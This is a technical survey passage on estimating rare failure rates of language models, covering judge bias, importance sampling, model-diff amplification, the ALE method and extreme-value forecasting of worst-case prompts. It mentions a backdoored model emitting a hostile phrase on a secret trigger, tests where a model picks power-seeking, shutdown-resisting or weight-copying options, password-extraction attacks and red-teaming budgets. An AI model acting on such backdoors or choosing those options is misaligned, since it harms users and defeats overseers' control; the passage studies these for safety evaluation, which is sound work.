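### When the judge is biased

The guarantee applies to the labels that the test receives and does not cover errors in those labels. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and the hypothesis is that the model fails more than 0.05% of the time. A model that never fails will still get about 180 flags in 18,000 queries, while a model at the threshold should have nine failures. The e-value will be very large and will grow with more queries, and a replication with the same judge will confirm the false pattern.

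*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by converting the threshold from a true failure rate to a flagged rate, using the same relation that corrected a judge's count earlier. For that judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold of 0.05% becomes 1.0445%, and a true rate of 0.1% becomes 1.089%, as before. Telling these two flagged rates apart at the 5% level, with about an 80% chance of success, takes roughly 330,000 queries instead of 18,000, even if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate those error rates from a small set of human labels and add a margin for the uncertainty. They found that their test was much weaker with estimated error rates than with known ones.

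Most of the DISCO tasks avoided this problem because programs checked the outputs by counting words, searching for hedging phrases or comparing pixels. Only the cat and handedness tasks needed a model to label the images. The low false discovery rates are therefore weak evidence of how DISCO would perform with a judge that has to recognise dangerous advice.

### True patterns and important ones

One of DISCO's confirmed discoveries is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. This difference is real but not urgent. The false discovery rate weights every reported pattern equally, regardless of importance, so a report with nine true claims about cats and one false claim about dangerous advice has a false discovery proportion of 10%.

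Trivial patterns also lower the standard of evidence for serious ones. Suppose a tester has ten hypotheses, eight of them harmless patterns with e-values above 100, and a ninth about dangerous advice with an e-value of 12. If the ninth were the only one to pass, it would need an e-value of at least 100. Ranked ninth, it passes with 12 because 9 × 12 = 108, which is above 100. A tester who intends to act on a serious claim should decide in advance to test it separately.

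The false discovery rate is an average over searches, so it can also be misleading when there is little to find. If a model has none of the behaviours being searched for and one search in ten reports a false pattern, the rate is 10%, even though every reported pattern is false.

A confirmed pattern has passed its threshold on queries that one language model wrote for it. Madras and colleagues warn that the pattern may not generalise to prompts written differently. The test also doesn't measure how far the behaviour exceeds the threshold or how often users send prompts like the test queries. A developer needs estimates of both to judge how much harm a failure mode causes.

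## Measuring a failure rate too low to count: importance sampling and ALE

The simplest way to measure a known failure's rate is to run a prompt many times and count the failures, but at a rate of one in 100,000, a precise estimate takes millions of rollouts. Several recent methods need far fewer because they sample from an altered model that fails more often, then use those samples to estimate the original model's failure rate. These methods mostly estimate the probability that one fixed prompt elicits the failure, whereas Kim and colleagues estimated rare failure rates across benchmark questions.

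### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues sent their 313 harmful requests to five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, the table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, in a single sample and in 10,000 samples.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
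| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of two models can depend on how many answers are sampled per request. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave them to more. This would happen if Llama's failures were spread over more requests than Qwen's, with a lower failure rate on each.

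The last column shows how many requests can fail, not how often each one does. A request with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted there, and if it is, it adds as much to the total as a request that fails half the time.

### How a judge's rare mistakes add up

The same arithmetic applies to the judge's errors. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful reply will still appear to fail on 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63% of requests. A human check of a few hundred replies would almost certainly miss an error rate that low.

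Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error, but they don't report its false-positive rate or correct for its errors. Their reference rates come from the same judge, so agreement with those rates can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

The Olmo results limit how common the judge's false alarms can be. If they were equally likely on every request, a rate above about two in 100,000 would have flagged more than the observed 17.9% of Olmo's requests. Even at that rate, at least 68% of requests would draw a truly harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's replies than on Olmo's, for example if Llama's refusals contain more detail. The reversal between Llama and Qwen is less certain, since a false-positive rate only three in 100,000 higher on Llama's replies could produce the whole gap of ten percentage points.

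One remedy is to require several flags before a request counts. With an average of one false alarm per request, 26% of harmless requests will get at least two flags, but only 0.4% will get five or more. The stricter rule also excludes most requests whose true failure rate is near one in 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for false alarms significantly lowered the success rates of several attack methods, and it recommends collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. But in the human checks in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than single answers, because most runs contained several harmful replies. Neither result establishes how far to trust a single flag among 10,000 answers.

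### Importance sampling

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can calculate exactly how likely the model is to write a given text by multiplying the probabilities of the text's word pieces. There are far too many harmful texts to add up all their probabilities, but importance sampling can estimate the sum from a sample of outputs, as it estimated failure rates over arithmetic questions.

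Write p(x) for the probability that the original model gives output x, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A second model, called the proposal model, gives x with probability q(x). The failure rate P is

P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The second form is an average over the proposal model's outputs. A tester can therefore draw k outputs from the proposal model and calculate

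P̂ = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

The ratio p/q is the weight of an output.

Suppose the original model fails only by giving answer A, which it does 0.01% of the time. The proposal model gives A 20% of the time, so each A has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 outputs from the proposal model, about 100 will be A, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.01%. Its relative standard error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million outputs to match that.

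Now suppose there is a second way of failing, answer B, which the proposal model rarely gives.

| Output | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Failure B | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3 |

The true failure rate is now 0.04%. About 95% of batches of 500 contain no B, and their estimates are around 0.01%, a quarter of the true rate. Nearly all the others contain one B, which adds 3/500 and raises the estimate to about 0.61%, roughly 15 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many batches, but almost no single batch comes close to it. A tester who sees only a batch without a B can't tell from it that the estimate is too low.

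False alarms also distort the estimate more in importance sampling than in a direct count. In the example with only answer A, the proposal model writes harmless replies 80% of the time and the original model 99.99% of the time, so a harmless reply has an average weight of 1.25. One false alarm among 500 outputs therefore adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which is 25 times the true rate. A tester should read the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

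### What importance sampling saved, and when it failed

The best proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one output would be enough to measure it, but building such a model requires already knowing that rate. Angell and colleagues instead used altered versions of each original model that gave harmful replies more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it moves the model further from the original and makes the weights less even. For each model, they used a tenth of the requests to choose a strength that balanced these effects, then used that strength for all the requests.

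Their estimates generally matched direct counts from 10,000 rollouts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples were enough for rates around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models made up facts or agreed too readily with the user, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Their method's advantage over direct sampling was larger for excessive agreement, which was rarer.

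The direct counts are too small to confirm the lowest estimates. A request with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 rollouts, and even a single failure would make the measured rate ten times too high. The comparison left out requests with no failures. One of the published estimates is five in a trillion, which no feasible direct count could check.

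Estimates that take less compute also made it practical to compare different wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 answers to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. Paraphrasing one request raised Qwen's estimated rate of harmful replies from 0.02% to 45%. A typical paraphrase will make less difference than the worst of 25, but an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another, so forecasts for unseen prompts have to allow for this variation.

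*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable test. It estimates how often a small story-writing model continues a harmless opening with toxic text, which happens about 1.2 times in 100,000. With its version of Angell and colleagues' method, 45% of the sampled stories were toxic. Yet over 40 repeats with 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, three times the rate. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000. Estimates can vary this much even when many of the samples are failures, if a few of those failures have most of the weight.

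Liu and colleagues propose a method that samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones, first by the model's internal activations and later by the judge's score. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failing answers' weights. In the best setting for the toxic stories, this estimate was as precise as one from about twice as many direct samples, a much smaller gain than Angell and colleagues report.

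The comparison on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. In one category, the original model failed 2.6% of the time and the proposal model 2.3%, so the comparison did not test importance sampling with a good proposal model. The failure was also not rare, since 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 failures.

### Amplifying the difference that training made

Developers often have two versions of a model, one from before a stage of training and one from after it. In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath used this to reveal rare behaviours in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. The method, logit-difference amplification, works on logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next word piece before it converts them into probabilities:

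amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before).

If training doubled the odds of one word piece against another, setting α = 3 multiplies those odds by a further factor of eight. The tester samples a word piece from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, recalculates both sets of logits and repeats.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about marriage, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 times, and once in 30 with α = 0.3. They also tested an OLMo model during a later stage of training. After 5% of that stage, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 rollouts, but the amplified version complied in one in 25. The fully trained model complied in one in 100.

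Neither amplified rate estimates the real one. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how often they occur.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used the idea to estimate failure rates with a method called logit-path extrapolation. They mix a model's logits with those of a less safe variant in different proportions and measure the failure rate at several mixtures. When the rate is well below 100%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows. They fit a line to the mixtures with failure rates below 50% and extend it to the original model.

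The "30×" in the title refers to sorting prompts, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts on which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 rollouts, then tested how well the method separated those with at least one compliance in 100,000 rollouts from those with none. This grouping is even more sensitive to the judge's errors than the 10,000-answer experiment. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would put 63% of the prompts with no actual compliance in the wrong group.

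A reader's comment on the post describes how the line can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the original model uses one insult once in a million replies and another once in 100,000, while the less safe variant uses only the first. Mixing in the variant makes the first insult common but not the second. The line then gives an estimate of one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 in a million.

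### ALE: amplify, locate, estimate

Logit-path extrapolation needs labelled outputs at several mixtures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reduces this requirement to a single batch.

In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to complete one line of code that compares a secret access token, a string that works like a password, with the one a user supplied. The comparison should take the same time whatever the user sends, because an ordinary equality test may stop at the first wrong character, and an attacker who measures the time can learn something about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model to write the secure version and wanted to know how often each model still writes the ordinary test. Two thousand rollouts per model typically contain no failures, and counting failures directly and reliably for both models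 takes a few hundred thousand. A program labels each output by parsing the code, which avoids the mistakes a language model judge could make.

**Amplify.** Call the base model M and the fine-tuned model N. For a next word piece u after the text h, the difference between them is

d(u|h) = log p_M(u|h) − log p_N(u|h).

ALE defines a family of models along this difference:

log p_α(u|h) = log p_M(u|h) + α d(u|h) − log Z_α(h),

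where Z_α(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0 this is the base model, and at α = −1 it is the fine-tuned one. Values above 0 undo the training and continue past the base model, so the insecure comparison becomes more common.

**Locate.** The tester now has to choose an α where failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line. ALE does this without labels. At each of a range of values, it generates about 128 outputs and calculates D(α), the average of log[p_α(y)/p_M(y)] over those outputs y. If amplification only turned good outputs into failures, D would depend on just the failure rate P and the base model's rate q:

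D = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

As P approaches 1, D levels off at −log q, so the height of the plateau gives a rough value for q. The formula then gives a rough P for every α. These values are rough because amplification also changes which good and bad outputs the model writes. ALE uses them only to find α*, the upper end of the straight section, which is 4.5 in the example.

**Estimate.** The tester draws about 1,000 new outputs at α* and labels them. The share of failures gives the rate there, P̂*. The slope comes from the same failures. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing outputs, P(α) = Σ p_α(y), with the sum running over the set H of failures. Differentiating it and dividing by P(α) gives

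d log P(α)/dα = Σ_{y in H} [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d log p_α(y)/dα.

The factor in square brackets is the share of output y among all failures. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average, over failures, of how fast each one's own log-probability changes with α. This quantity is called the score of an output, and the equation is the score identity. For an output made of word pieces y_1, y_2 and so on, the score is

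G(y) = Σ_t [d(y_t|h_t) − average of d(u|h_t) over u drawn from p_α].

Both terms use probabilities that the sampling has already calculated. With ŝ for the average score of the sampled failures, the estimated rate at any other point β is

P̂(β) = P̂* · exp[(β − α*) ŝ].

In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) at α* = 4.5 were failures. The base model is 4.5 steps from α*, and the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps from it. Over 5.5 steps, an error of only 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

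### Why the choice of α matters

A model with only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the base model fails 0.1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.01%. The formulas then give these exact values, without any sampling error:

| α* | Failure rate there | Expected failures in 1,024 | Slope | Estimate for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 2.28 | 0.0104% |
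| 2 | 9.1% | 93 | 2.09 | 0.017% |
| 3 | 50.1% | 513 | 1.15 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 931 | 0.21 | 32% |

At α* = 1 the formula is almost exact, but ten failures are too few to measure the slope well. At α* = 4 there are plenty of failures, but the curve has flattened, so the estimate is useless. ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled outputs are failures.

Measuring where failures are common also makes the result less sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs, a direct count for the fine-tuned model would be about 100 times too high. At α* = 2, the same judge would only double ALE's estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this, because programs labelled all their outputs.

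### How accurate ALE was

They compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task. In 29 of these the model completed a short expression, as in the example, and in 12 it wrote a whole function from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code both works and is secure. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On the 32 short-expression targets where both methods gave an estimate, ALE had a median error of a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four settings with the same number of labels.

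The 41 exclude targets with fewer than five failures in the direct count, as well as one pair of models on which ALE gave no estimate. Without the 50% limit, ALE would have overestimated that pair's two rates by factors of 11 and 71. The researchers introduced the limit after they had the direct counts for this pair. When they repeated the short-expression tests with a stricter rule for choosing α*, ALE was within a factor of three for 30 of 35 targets and gave no estimate for the other five.

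Importance sampling can use the same outputs, because their probabilities under both models are known. Reichherzer and colleagues tried it on ALE's batch and on a batch at a different α, using labelled trial runs to choose that α. On the short expressions, the version with trial runs was the most accurate method, with a median error of 1.19 against 1.36 for ALE. It needed about four times as many labels as ALE but only slightly more rollouts in total, so ALE's saving matters mainly where labels are expensive.

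The whole functions were harder because they can fail in several ways. For five of the 12, the table shows the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means the two are equal. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and training step | Failures in direct count | Coverage | ALE | Importance sampling, ALE's batch | Importance sampling, with trial runs |
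|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| File loading, step 8 | 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| File loading, step 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Key size, step 8 | 18 in 200,192 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

When coverage was low, importance sampling overestimated some failure rates and underestimated others by large factors, as in the example with failures A and B. It was more accurate than ALE when coverage was high. But a tester can't tell whether coverage is high without doing the direct count that importance sampling is supposed to replace.

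ALE's good result for file loading at training step 8 may be partly luck. All the failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe way of loading a file but didn't catch an error that the test triggers. At step 8, the amplified failures that ALE used to calculate its slope included none of these programs, and ALE can't test whether the two kinds of failure become rarer at the same speed. At step 9, its estimate was eight times too low. All the evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

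### Access, labels and assumptions

| Method | Access needed | Outputs to label | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | answers only | about 100 divided by the failure rate, for a 10% standard error | independent rollouts |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | the model's weights, to build an altered version and calculate probabilities | trial runs, then 500 to 1,000 per prompt | the altered version often writes every important kind of failure |
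| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | internal activations and control over sampling | 1,024 to 14,336 per prompt in the tests, plus scores for unfinished answers | similar beginnings are about equally likely to end in failure |
| Logit-path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | all next-word probabilities of the model and a less safe variant | up to 100 at each of several mixtures | the log failure rate follows a straight line |
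| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | all next-word probabilities of two versions of the model | one batch of about 1,000 | the log failure rate stays straight from α* to the target |

If the assumption for Weighted Ensemble sampling is wrong, the estimates become less precise but remain correct on average. More samples won't correct an estimate that relies on a line being straight when the line actually bends. An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model has to use direct sampling, so in practice the other methods are for developers and people who study open models.

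### Only a defined failure has a rate

Every method in the table needs a rule for which outputs count as failures, and most use that rule to decide where to sample. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the rule changes after sampling. They first counted stories above a high toxicity score, then lowered the threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the error grew from 3% to 58% because the proposal model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The Weighted Ensemble samples still gave estimates within 1% to 14% of the new rate, but someone had to define the new rule before those estimates could be made.

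Amplification can reveal a behaviour that nobody has defined. Goodfire applied it to a model with a backdoor, which someone had trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 rollouts, and amplification raised this to one in 50. A person reading a few hundred amplified outputs would probably notice the phrase without knowing the trigger, and could then write a rule to count it.

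## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

Importance sampling and ALE estimate how often one known prompt produces a failure. Once a model is deployed, people send it millions of untested prompts, and a few of these may be far riskier than any in the test. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced a method for forecasting the failure rates of the riskiest prompts. A tester measures the failure rate of each test prompt, estimates how fast the highest rates climb as the number of prompts grows, and extends that trend to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

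### Worst prompt, frequent failures, any failure

The method starts from the elicitation probability of each prompt, written p(x). For n deployment prompts x_1 to x_n, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

worst-query risk = the largest of p(x_1), …, p(x_n)

behaviour frequency = the share of prompts with p(x) > τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x_1)) (1 − p(x_2)) … (1 − p(x_n))

Behaviour frequency counts only prompts that produce the failure routinely, meaning more often than a threshold τ that the tester chooses. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once.

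Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. Suppose a deployment has 100,000 prompts, one of which fails 90% of the time while the others never fail. Both risks are then 90%. If every prompt instead has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Blocking the worst prompt would eliminate the risk in the first case but barely reduce the aggregate risk in the second.

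To forecast all three, Jones and colleagues estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by one prompt in n. They use Q(n) as the forecast of worst-query risk among n prompts. For behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals τ and take 1/n as the frequency. For aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

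### A line through the ten highest scores

A test of 1,000 prompts can't show Q(100,000) directly. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extending a line through the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

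log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three standard shapes. Under one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the maximum is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). For large x, the probability of exceeding x is therefore about e^(−(x−μ)/β), and its logarithm is linear in x with slope −1/β.

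To fit the line, the tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred from a published plot that the i-th highest of m scores gets S = i/(m + 1). Ordinary least squares then gives a and b. The score that one prompt in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

−log n = a Q_ψ(n) + b, which gives Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

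Jones and colleagues print this last formula with the sign of b reversed, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, and the forecast continues at that pace:

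| One prompt in | −log p | ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

With the printed sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be 99% instead of 4.6%. The published forecasts are far too accurate to have been calculated with that sign, so the error is probably only a misprint.

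The same line gives the other two measures. It reaches a 50% failure probability at about one prompt in 47 million, the behaviour frequency for τ = 50%. Among 100,000 prompts, the riskiest 0.1% would produce about 2.5 failures on average if the model answered each prompt once. The aggregate risk is therefore above 90%, even though the worst prompt probably fails in only about one answer in eight.

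A small error in the measured scores can produce a large error in the forecast. If the one-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 4.4%, and at 2% it would be 29%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but the ten highest scores of any test span only about a factor of ten in rarity.

### How close the forecasts came

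Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

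The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the test scores, so ordinary prompts determine the forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
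|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. But most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

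The method needs a reasonably large test. With 100 test prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, its average error was 2.15, slightly worse than the baseline's 2.10. With 1,000 test prompts, its error was 1.29 and the baseline's was 2.03. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. That figure is based on few cases, because 100,000 prompts contain only one deployment set of 90,000, so nineteen substances and four models give at most 76 forecasts.

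Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. Even a tester who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the maximum in about 63% of cases, because the highest of n elicitation probabilities exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. By that standard, the line's forecasts are more cautious than they appear when compared with the 50% that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method.

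Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of this bias. The highest score in a test of 1,000 is treated as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity varies from test to test and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that. The fitted line therefore tends to be too steep. A different rule for assigning rarities removes this bias, but not the random error.

### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming budgets

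Besides dangerous requests, which usually come from people trying to misuse a model, Jones and colleagues studied ordinary system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a model for its own product. They generated about 100,000 of these, such as prompts for a legal or sales assistant, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under each. One option was always misaligned: seeking power, resisting shutdown, or copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose this option.

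The errors of 0.06 and 0.12 in the table are small partly because many of the probabilities were large, which leaves little room for error on this scale. A forecast of 50% for a true value of 60% has an error of only 0.08. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the model above 50%, the errors were 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model may also choose differently in a quiz than it would as an agent.

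Another experiment used the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for red teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. The tester could buy many attack prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku or a tenth to a hundredth as many from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After sampling 100 to 1,000 prompts from each, the tester forecast which purchase would contain the most effective attack. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

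Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts in this experiment were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Haiku's larger number of prompts requires a longer extrapolation, so this bias would tend to favour Haiku.

### When the worst prompts are of another kind

Extending the line assumes that it stays straight, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it bends for many common distributions, including the bell curve. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. A slight bend matters little when forecasting for ten times as many prompts as were tested, but it may matter a great deal when going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion, which is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues tested the method over a factor of at most 1,000.

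The problem is worse if deployment contains a rare group of prompts that the test missed. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a group on which the model fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the group, and if it does, the line forecasts a worst-query risk of 13% among 100,000 prompts. A deployment of that size will contain about ten prompts from the group, so the actual risk will almost certainly be 90% or more. Fitting the line more carefully doesn't help, because the scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the group.

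Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of such errors on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had generated the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, so those prompts were probably more alike than real ones, which makes their 34% rate of underestimates a poor guide to other data.

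The forecast also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to a model will break this assumption. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They also prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two mixtures of prompts can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst prompts.

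Their remedy is to fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, using many simulated pairs of test and deployment sets. On passwords not used in training, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal them. The method needs a safeguard that passes on a training signal only if following it would lower the risk score concerned. Without the safeguard, the forecast still improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare group, which a tester facing an unknown failure mode doesn't have.

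### A fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm

In most of the experiments on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a keyword within that sentence, rather than measuring how often the model gave harmful answers. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same information.

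A tester can't correct for this by multiplying the finished forecast. Suppose harmful answers are ten times as likely as the fixed sentence. In the example, the 13% forecast for 100,000 prompts would become 129%, which is impossible. If the tester instead multiplies the measured probabilities first, to 1% and 10%, and then fits the line, the forecast is 56%. The tester therefore has to measure the probability of harm itself, or know how it relates to the probability of the sentence, before making a forecast.

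Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecast's average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest rate in the test. When the highest rate was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

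The highest measured rates are partly the result of sampling error. If 1,000 prompts all fail 1% of the time and a tester samples 100 answers to each, the highest measured rate will probably be 5% or 6%. The top ten rates will then seem to rise with the number of prompts, even though every prompt is equally risky. The researchers' check can't reveal this error because they measured the deployment prompts in the same way. A tester can avoid it by taking new samples for the top prompts before fitting the line.

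### New wordings of familiar requests

Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of harm. In 2026 they tested how well such estimates predict the risk of unseen prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

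1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 2% of test prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The predictions closely matched the results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request landed in the deployment set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a new wording of a request already in the test. Assigning whole requests to one set or the other would have shown whether the predictions carry over to new requests.

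The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the test contained, because F(τ) is 1 above the highest harm probability in the test, which makes the predicted risk zero for any number of prompts. Angell and colleagues mention extreme value theory but don't use it to extrapolate. Their result supports using measured harm in place of a fixed sentence, but they didn't test the straight line.

### Rare outputs from a model without randomness

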